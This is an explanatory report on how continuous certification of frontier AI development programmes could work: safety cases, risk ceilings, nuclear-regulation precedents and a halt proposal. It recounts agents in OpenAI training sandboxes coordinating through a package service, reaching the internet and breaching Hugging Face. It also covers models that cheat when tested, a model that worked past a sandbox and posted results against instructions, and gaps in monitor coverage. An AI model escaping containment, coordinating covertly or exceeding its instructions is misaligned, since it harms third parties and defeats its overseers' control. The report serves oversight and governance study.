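# Continuous certification of AI development programmes as "safe enough": how it could work and what evidence it would need

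## What would be certified, and why one test is not enough

Continuous certification of AI development programmes is a proposed form of oversight for companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. An outside body would judge whether a company's whole research and development effort keeps the risk of catastrophe below an agreed level, and that judgement would stay valid only while the conditions it rests on hold. The catastrophes include biological attacks or cyberattacks carried out with an AI system's help, and the loss of human control over such a system. Any of them could begin while a company is training a model, while its own staff are using one, or after the public gains access. The judgement would therefore cover the whole development programme, meaning everything the company does to build and run its AI: its models, training runs, internal use, computing systems,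 staff, rules and decisions.

Certification is a decision by an outside body that something meets a standard. It is easy to confuse with the evaluations, audits and safety cases that inform it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). One evaluation might measure skill at hacking, another whether the model lies. An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices, using non-public information such as training records or interviews with staff. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Testers can find nothing alarming in a model, and auditors can confirm that the company reported the tests honestly, before anybody has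 decided how much risk is acceptable or whether the company is within that limit.

### Model, release or programme

A certificate could cover a model, a decision to release a model, or a programme, and it would support a different conclusion in each case.

| What the certificate covers | What assessors examine | What a pass supports | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | One version, in a fixed set-up, on a set of tests | This version did not show the dangerous ability or conduct in those tests | Other versions, and how anyone uses the model |
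| A release decision | The model with its safeguards, its expected users and the terms of access | Releasing it on these terms keeps risk within the standard | Training, internal use, and models that the company never releases |
| A development programme | Training runs, internal use, computing systems, staff, rules and decisions, along with the models | The company keeps risk within the standard across its work, while stated conditions hold | Other companies' work, and whatever the assessors cannot see |

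Even a careful release test may have no bearing on the risks from a company's internal use of the same model. Suppose an imaginary company submits a chat model for release. Outside testers spend weeks trying to extract instructions for a biological weapon, the model's filters stop every attempt, and the testers rightly pass it. Meanwhile, the company's engineers use the model without its filters as a coding assistant, with passwords to the computers training the next model. An automated monitor covers some of those sessions, but nobody reads its alerts at weekends. If the model started to tamper with its successor, days could pass before anyone noticed.

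### The Hugging Face incident

In a real case in July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

The trouble began two months earlier, in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), over May and June the company started training several new research models that it did not plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Many had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May an agent left a note on the service asking other agents for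 a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way through it to the open internet.

Staff saw parts of this. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the package service completely. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

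ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with certain safeguards switched off to learn the full extent of the models' abilities. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, looking for help. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One of the unreleased research models did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

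Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on the company's internal network on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI came forward publicly on 21 July.

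Testing a model only as a product can miss how it behaves in the laboratory. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company reported that adding the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold. An assessor who tested only the customer set-up would have recorded an accurate low figure, but it would not have applied to the agents running without those protections on OpenAI's research network.

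Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

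### What testing the final version can and cannot catch

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, meaning the saved version of a model that a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, points to three limitations:

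- Some of the gravest risks may arise during internal deployment, a company's own use of a model for practical work, often long before release. A misaligned model might start running somewhere in the company outside its developers' control, or try to corrupt its successor.
- Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model. Whether monitors cover every place where it runs, and how staff respond to worrying behaviour, are facts about the company.
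- Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how the model behaves. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, made a similar complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): models increasingly cheat, and they learn when they are under evaluation.

Apollo had a stake in this conclusion because it was preparing at the time to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company for a sustained period with some of the access its staff have. The order of events still supports the conclusion. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so outsiders had no pre-release version to test, and the break-in happened during a test.

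GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data. Testers might have seen this tendency beforehand if they had given the model impossible tasks under weak safeguards, and OpenAI now tests for much the same thing. But those testers would still have learned nothing about the missing monitors or the advice on 27 June to let the run continue.

Testing the finished product with its safeguards is still the right approach when the danger is that a member of the public will misuse it. Measuring a model's raw abilities before release also helps a developer decide which safeguards the model needs, and OpenAI used ExploitGym for this purpose. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of tests and fixes that can inform the decision to release. Outsiders improve that cycle because they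 bring specialist knowledge and think of tests that the company's own staff did not.

The weak step is inferring a claim about the world from a test result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that safety cases often rely on: that a model which does not show a capability under test probably cannot do harm with it, and that evaluators will see early signs before dangerous capabilities arrive. Both premises assume that testing happens safely before the danger arises, but in July the two coincided. Even in calmer conditions, test results generalise poorly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is difficult to make them informative outside the specific settings of the test. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get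 weeks.

### From approving models to judging programmes

Proposals for something wider than a release test predate the incident by about two years. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. American regulators approve drugs and aircraft this way. The scheme would apply only to the largest AI projects and would require approval at two stages. Before a large training run, the firm would need an authorisation covering its timetable, expected capabilities and security measures. Before deployment, it would have to pass experiments matched to requirements that the regulator had drawn up while the model was training, and scrutiny would continue after release.

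Before OpenAI's May 2026 runs began, a regulator at the training gate could have asked how the company isolated its agents, provided that the runs were large enough to fall under the scheme. The deployment gate would never have applied. *Certified Safe* does foresee that firms might run uncertified models internally, where a regulator would struggle to notice, but it treats this as noncompliance, whereas at OpenAI internal use was routine.

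In a second proposal from 2024, *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues argued that a one-time approval cannot keep up with systems that learn and change, and proposed "dynamic certification" instead. The certifier first permits a narrow use under strict constraints and gathers evidence on how the system performs. It then widens the permission, or restricts or revokes it if performance degrades or new risks appear. In their example, a drone is first allowed to fly over the countryside in daylight and, if it performs well, is later allowed to fly at night and over more populated areas.

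The proposal concerns embodied AI, such as robots and drones. Its idea that permission should expand or shrink with the evidence applies well to frontier companies too. Its assumption that failures in the first, narrow stage do little harm is harder to rely on there, because OpenAI's agents did their damage from a setting the company had built to confine them.

Neither scheme covered a whole company. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues went further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, calling for audits of a company's safety and security practices as a whole and arguing that harm can arise "even when a model is never deployed in external-facing systems".

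Governments and companies moved in the same direction after the summer. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). On 18 November he recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet binding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want a body like FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

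The nearest thing to an assessment of a programme is a pilot at OpenAI, which signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, on 16 November (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work within OpenAI for four months, examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, evaluations and internal deployment, and publish reports. The team has no standard to certify against, and OpenAI has acknowledged in a statement that no standards for embedded evaluations exist (quoted in Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). As of December 2026, no frontier AI company holds a continuous certificate for its development programme, and no body issues one.

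A scheme that did issue a certificate would start with a standard, set by someone with the authority to decide how much risk is tolerable and what a company must show. The company responds with a safety case, which is its argument that it meets the standard. For OpenAI in the spring of 2026, that argument would have included the claim that agents in training cannot reach the internet unless staff allow it. The company supports its argument with test results, attempts to break the sandboxes, and records of which monitors cover which work. Assessors check this evidence and add to it. The certifying body can then grant the certificate, refuse it, or grant it with limits, for instance by barring cybersecurity evaluations with safeguards off until monitors cover them.

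Once issued, the certificate remains valid only while its conditions are met. A scheduled review can renew it. A material change, meaning one large enough to cast doubt on an earlier safety conclusion, immediately reopens the safety argument and may lead to withdrawal. The sighting of an agent on the open internet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, would have contradicted OpenAI's argument. But the certifier could have acted on it only if it had been told, and even the OpenAI leaders who handled the 5 July security incident did not yet know that the message board existed.

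## How much risk counts as safe enough

Even a certifier who had known in May that OpenAI's agents could reach the open internet would have needed a rule for deciding whether the company could carry on. The rule depends on a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that those setting the standard will accept. They can express it in four main ways:

- A numerical ceiling limits the chance of severe harm over a stated period, for instance to 1 in 10,000 a year. Assessors have to estimate that chance.
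- Under a "reasonably practicable" rule, the company keeps reducing risk until the next safeguard would cost too much for the safety it buys. Assessors estimate what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes.
- A capability threshold ties safeguards to what a model can do. Assessors test for the dangerous ability, then check that the safeguards work.
- A "no added risk" rule compares the company's model with the tools people already have. Assessors need a baseline and a measure of the difference.

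All four also need a definition of severe harm, which can differ even between one company's documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that could cause severe harm, defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year would be harder to meet under the second definition because many more events count.

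### A number: the American nuclear safety goals

The best-documented precedent for putting a number on acceptable risk comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors and adopted safety goals for them in August 1986. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), regulators had long required "no undue risk" to the public without working out how much risk remained. Nobody had a method for calculating it until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and an NRC inquiry called for a clearer statement of how safe reactors should be.

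The NRC first set a general goal that nuclear plants should bring individuals no significant additional risk to life and health, then defined it with numerical limits. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A second limit applies the same percentage to cancer deaths among people living within ten miles. If other accidents killed 50 in every 100,000 people a year, the first limit would allow a plant to add one death a year for every two million people living within a mile.

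Nobody can observe a risk that small at a single plant, so the NRC used benchmarks for earlier events in an accident. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each would happen, and add up the estimates. In 1990 the NRC endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage. For new designs it also accepted a target that the containment, the structure that holds radioactive material in, should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents. Multiplying the two figures gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for core damage with containment failure.

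The NRC had separately proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Its staff spent years trying to define a large release but gave up in 1993, after finding that the guideline was several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to support.

A certifier could set a similar hierarchy of limits for AI, with a limit on catastrophe at the top and limits on warning events, such as agents escaping a sandbox, further down. Warning events happen often enough to leave records, but it is hard to work out the risk of catastrophe from them. Engineers can model how a damaged reactor core might breach its containment, whereas there is no comparable model of how often an escaped agent leads to a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident is a single case, so it is very little evidence of the rate.

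The NRC says its 1986 statement was not a regulation, although it influenced later rules. The commission used the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, and left licensing decisions to the regulations. In 1990 it concluded that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, even though a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health goals. The precedent therefore supports rule-writers who want a target, but it offers much less support for granting or withdrawing one company's certificate based on an estimated probability.

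### Sharing a ceiling among developers

The nuclear benchmarks apply to each reactor separately. A catastrophe from AI could start at any frontier company and harm people everywhere, so a government might prefer one ceiling for the whole industry. Suppose it allows a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 in a million, and five companies are developing frontier models. Each company has four routes to harm: a biological attack aided by its model, a cyberattack aided by its model, loss of control during internal use, and loss of control after release. An equal split would allow each company a risk of 20 in a million a year, and each of its routes 5 in a million.

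Giving each company an equal share of the allowed risk is not obviously fair. A company with far more users may create more opportunities for misuse, and one with the most capable unreleased models may create more risk from internal use. A regulator could instead set the shares by expected risk or by benefit to the public, but it would have to defend the result.

The example also assumes that the risks can be added, which is very nearly right for small, independent risks. Twenty routes at 5 in a million each give a combined chance of 99.995 in a million, rather than 100. If a single flaw could cause several catastrophes, adding the risks overstates the chance of at least one, which errs on the side of caution. But each figure has to include problems that start at other organisations. Hugging Face's risk in July, for example, depended partly on OpenAI's sandboxes.

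If a sixth company enters, the regulator has to choose between shrinking everyone's share and accepting more risk overall.

| Chance per million per year | Five developers | Six developers, same total | Six developers, same shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Each developer | 20 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Each route at one developer | 5 | 4.2 | 5 |

If the total stays the same, every existing company must cut its risk by a sixth even though nothing in its own programme has changed. A company that had only just met the old limit would lose its certificate. The regulator could avoid this by reserving some shares for newcomers from the start.

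It would also need a reserve for routes that nobody has thought of. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the principle that no single issue should take up more than about 10% of a limit. In the five-company example, biological attacks account for 25%. A 10% cap would allow each route 10 in a million across the industry, or 2 in a million per company. The four known routes would then use 40% of the ceiling and leave 60% for routes the assessors had missed. Limits this low are hard to verify, because testing alone would take an impractical number of observations.

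### Reducing risk until the cost is too high

In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed pairs of numbers, each with an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal. They also wanted plants to keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable", the American nuclear counterpart of "reasonably practicable". Even a plant that met the other rules would have to make any improvement that cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million for each early death averted.

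In 1983 the NRC adopted a cost-benefit guideline for a trial period, then left it out of the final statement in 1986. Its advisers had come to fear that such calculations would dominate safety decisions. The NRC still weighs costs when it considers ordering safety improvements beyond those needed for adequate protection.

For AI, the result would depend heavily on how bad a catastrophe the assessors assumed. Suppose a monitoring system costs $200 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a disaster from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, the system averts two expected deaths a year at $100 million each, which looks extravagant. If it would kill a million people, the system averts 200 expected deaths a year at $1 million each, which looks cheap.

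Another weakness of basing a certificate on this kind of rule is that a company could adopt every affordable safeguard and still run a programme that is far too dangerous. The rule works better alongside a ceiling on risk, where it stops a company just below the limit from ignoring cheap improvements.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Frontier companies have mostly built their policies around capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of the capabilities it tracks, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat through connected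 tools without human intervention.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the 2025 version of the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

OpenAI applies the thresholds in stages. It first runs automated tests, using preset scores as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can commission deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company's leaders make the final decision.

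The main attraction of a capability threshold is that assessors can test an ability today without estimating the yearly chance of a disaster. But the threshold only determines when safeguards become necessary. How much risk may remain once they are in place depends on how "sufficiently minimize" is interpreted. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from several kinds of risk, but it gives no figure for an acceptable probability. Instead, it describes the decision to accept the remaining risk in terms of capability tiers and "appropriate safety margins". An outside certifier would have to supply that figure, supply some other test of sufficiency, or defer to the company's judgement.

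Two of OpenAI's practices would suit a certificate well. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A certifier could write those conditions into the terms of the certificate.

### Standards that move with competitors

The effect of a "no added risk" rule depends on its baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline. A model that helps a novice far more than those tools did crosses the threshold even if a rival's model already offers the same help.

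Elsewhere, the same document allows the baseline to change. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

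Those conditions limit the damage, but total risk can still climb. Suppose a rival's careless release raises the yearly chance of a biological attack to 10 in 10,000. If a second company then loosens its safeguards and adds another 0.5 in 10,000, it increases the total by only 5%. The same step would use up half of a fixed industry-wide ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has replaced a mostly fixed safety commitment with one that depends partly on its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities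 far outstripped safety research. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in version 3.4, effective from 8 July.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the company's main reason for the change as a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. One of the people who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, which would mean the old pledge was less binding than many readers thought.

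The argument may be a sound guide to what Anthropic should do, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's programme is safe. Under a policy of this kind, a company whose risk is three times the agreed ceiling would pause while it was well ahead of its rivals, but could continue with the same models and safeguards once a rival caught up. A rival's progress is not a reasonable ground for certifying the company as "safe enough". The certifier would also have to measure the company's lead, which requires confidential information about firms it may have no right to inspect.

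Under a risk budget, a new competitor lowers every developer's limit, whereas under a policy like Anthropic's, stronger competition can remove a reason to stop.

A government might decide to let a company whose risk is above the ceiling carry on, perhaps because it considers the alternative worse. It can do so openly, without asking a certifier to call the programme safe. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without action from regulators. This collective action problem is a reason for a common standard, because if every serious competitor has to meet the same ceiling, a company that meets it loses much less ground to the others.

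### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Any standard must settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. The "affirmative safety" proposal puts it on the developer, which must show that its activities keep risk below the accepted level before it may go ahead, rather than on a regulator to prove danger. Under this rule, OpenAI could have let its evaluation continue after the security alert of 27 June only if someone had shown that the agents were still contained.

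The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) would make this principle binding law. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sorts AI systems by how many of three traits they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
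| 0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a company assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including control and shutdown |
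| 4 | Above a set amount of computing power | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The proposal sensibly requires stronger evidence from a company as its systems become harder to control. But it leaves national authorities to set the authorised level of risk for tier 2, so it does not settle how much risk is tolerable. It also misstates its main precedent. The Future of Life Institute claims that American nuclear plants may operate only if an approved study puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. The NRC history gives one in 10,000 as the benchmark for core damage and one in a million as the guideline for a large release, and the commission made neither a condition for a licence.

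No developer of a large neural network can now provide what Tier 3 requires. The institute expects AI to help by writing programs that people can formally verify, in place of opaque networks. Until that works, the tier amounts to a ban on deployment. Before training a Tier 2 model, a company need only register it, so risky internal use could go unexamined.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

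One obvious objection to standards that rely on a probability is that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, from systems that change every few months. Experience in the nuclear industry supports this objection, even though engineers there have long records of how equipment fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and operator. In the original risk studies, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was twice as likely.

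The parts of nuclear risk that the NRC could not quantify are especially relevant to AI. Its 1983 policy statement left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks. The risk of AI-assisted attacks is similarly hard to measure because it depends on what attackers want and how they respond to safeguards. The commissioners also agreed that how well a plant is managed is vital to its safety but could not be quantified as other factors could. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was in how the work was managed, including the missing monitors and the advice to let the run continue.

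The NRC's advisers accepted much of this but still wanted numerical goals. Although they described a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk" in 1987, they argued that goals would help regulators and companies make more balanced and consistent decisions. A rough estimate can show that one route to harm poses far more risk than the others, or that a programme's risk is nearer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000. Any certifier that passes a programme accepts some chance of disaster even if it gives no number, and leaving the number out makes that chance harder for outsiders to challenge.

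Uncertainty can also count against the developer. If credible estimates of a programme's risk range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the developer has not shown that the programme meets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, so under an affirmative rule it would not get a certificate.

These replies justify using a number as a target, but the estimates are still not good enough for a precise pass mark. A workable standard would probably follow the NRC's approach. Capability thresholds and required safeguards would govern day-to-day decisions, and the people who write these rules would use the number to judge whether the rules are strict enough.

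### The case for a halt

Some researchers think no standard could currently work for the most advanced systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that governments should halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The institute has long warned that such systems could cause human extinction. In their view, nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. A certifier would therefore not know what evidence to ask for.

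They add that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, which they consider unacceptable. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 10% chance is about 1 in 190 a year, some 50 times the ceiling in the worked example. The expert figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they would have to be about 50 times too high for the risk to fall to that ceiling.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's cap on training is a thousand times higher than the proposed ban. The coalition would also track AI chips and restrict research that makes training more efficient, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling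 about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and once trained, it could do harm simply by running.

They acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of AI, inspections could expose sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. The political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and a secret project might defeat it.

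Mandatory certification with the burden of proof on developers would act as a halt on superintelligence projects if no company could show that its project was safe enough. But a national scheme would not bind foreign developers, and certifiers under commercial or political pressure might accept weak evidence. A global ban is meant to address both problems, though it would be much harder to bring about.

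A halt would still require outside judgement. Existing models would stay in use under the agreement, and people could misuse them. Someone would also have to decide when to lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for doing so might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. These conditions include no numerical threshold, so the coalition would have to decide what evidence was enough to meet them.

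## The safety case and how to keep it current

A developer that bears the burden of proof has to set out its reasons in a form that outsiders can check. Several hazardous industries use a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to British nuclear power in 1965.

Researchers adapted the safety case to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: that a model could not cause a catastrophe if it tried, that its controls would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offered safety cases as one way to do so. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments and warned that a full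 case could run to hundreds of pages. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was trying to apply safety cases to its own training runs.

### Building the argument

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The argument explains why that fact supports the claim. A developer could build a case from these parts as follows:

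1. Describe the setting, including the version of the model, what it can reach and who is using it.
2. State the top claim, which is that risk in this setting stays within the standard.
3. Split the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to check.
4. Explain why the top claim follows if all the sub-claims are true.
5. Attach evidence to each sub-claim, and explain how the evidence supports it.
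6. List the assumptions that the evidence does not establish, and what would show each one to be false.

Developers can easily leave out the explanation of why their evidence supports a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If a model failed all 50 hacking tasks in a test, for example, that would support the claim only if the tasks resemble what attackers would need to do and the model performed as well as it could. Once the developer writes those conditions down, a reviewer can ask for proof of each.

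### A claim tree for one training run

A hypothetical company is using reinforcement learning to train a model to write software. Its agents work in sandboxes with a code editor and an offline library of software packages. The company's top claim is that the run's yearly chance of causing severe harm stays below 5 in a million, the amount the five-company risk budget allocated to one route to harm. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

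| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct: agents rarely try to get round their limits | Weekly tests of saved versions, and a review of sampled sessions | The model behaves in tests as it does in training |
| Containment: an agent that tries almost never gets out | Repeated break-out attempts by staff and by the company's strongest models | The company has a complete list of the services that agents can reach |
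| Monitoring: an automated monitor flags nearly every agent that gets out | Trials with planted misconduct, and records of which sessions the monitor covers | Agents' written reasoning gives away what they are doing |
| Response: staff stop a flagged agent before it does severe harm | Drills, including some at weekends | Severe harm takes longer than stopping the agent |

The reasoning that joins them is that severe harm requires all four protections to fail in turn. Suppose agents make 100 serious attempts a year to escape and 1 in 1,000 succeeds, which gives 0.1 escapes a year. If the monitor misses 1 escape in 100, and staff fail to stop 1 in 100 of those it flags, about 2% of escapes go unchecked, or roughly one every 500 years. To reach 5 in a million, the company must also argue that only about 1 in 400 unchecked escapes would cause severe harm. Nobody has data for that last figure,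 and a reviewer who saw only the impressive results for containment and monitoring might not notice that the conclusion depends on it.

Multiplying the figures also assumes that the protections fail independently. If the weakness that lets an agent out also hides it from the monitor, the monitor misses every escape and the risk is about 50 times higher. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were on a network with a way out and the company's automated monitors did not cover them.

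### Changing one thing

Suppose the company gives its agents a search tool that fetches web pages through a company server. The model has not changed, but each branch of the tree loses some support.

The containment argument loses the most evidence. The list of services that agents can reach is out of date, and the people and models who tried to break out did so without the tool. Their tests of the isolation between sandboxes are still valid evidence, as long as the tool gives agents no new way to leave one another messages.

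The monitor's results come from coding sessions, so nobody knows how often it would catch misuse of the web. Its coverage records also need to include traffic through the new server. The weekly conduct tests remain accurate for a model without web access, but an agent with the tool has new opportunities to misbehave, such as looking up the answers to its tasks, and may read pages where strangers have planted instructions.

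Staff can stop an agent as quickly as before, but they cannot recall a request it has already sent to someone else's computer. The assumption that staff can stop an agent before it causes severe harm therefore needs to be re-examined.

The change also breaks the reasoning in the middle of the tree. An agent could now do harm through a channel it has permission to use, without escaping, so the chain of four failures no longer covers every route to harm. The company would need a new sub-claim about what agents can do through the tool, because repeating the old tests with the tool switched on would not fix the reasoning. Meanwhile, the certifier would decide whether the certificate stayed in force.

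A case can also lose support when the model changes, which happens continually during training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one test it spent an hour finding a weakness, then posted its results on a public site despite instructions to share them only internally. Any confidence in the sandbox gained from earlier models depended partly on the assumption, easily left unstated, that a model would give up when blocked.

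OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because steps that looked acceptable one by one could add up to something nobody would have approved. The company then replayed a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor and restored limited access. The repair was sensible, but the replay gives little evidence about new kinds of failure, since it drew on the same experience that had prompted the safeguards.

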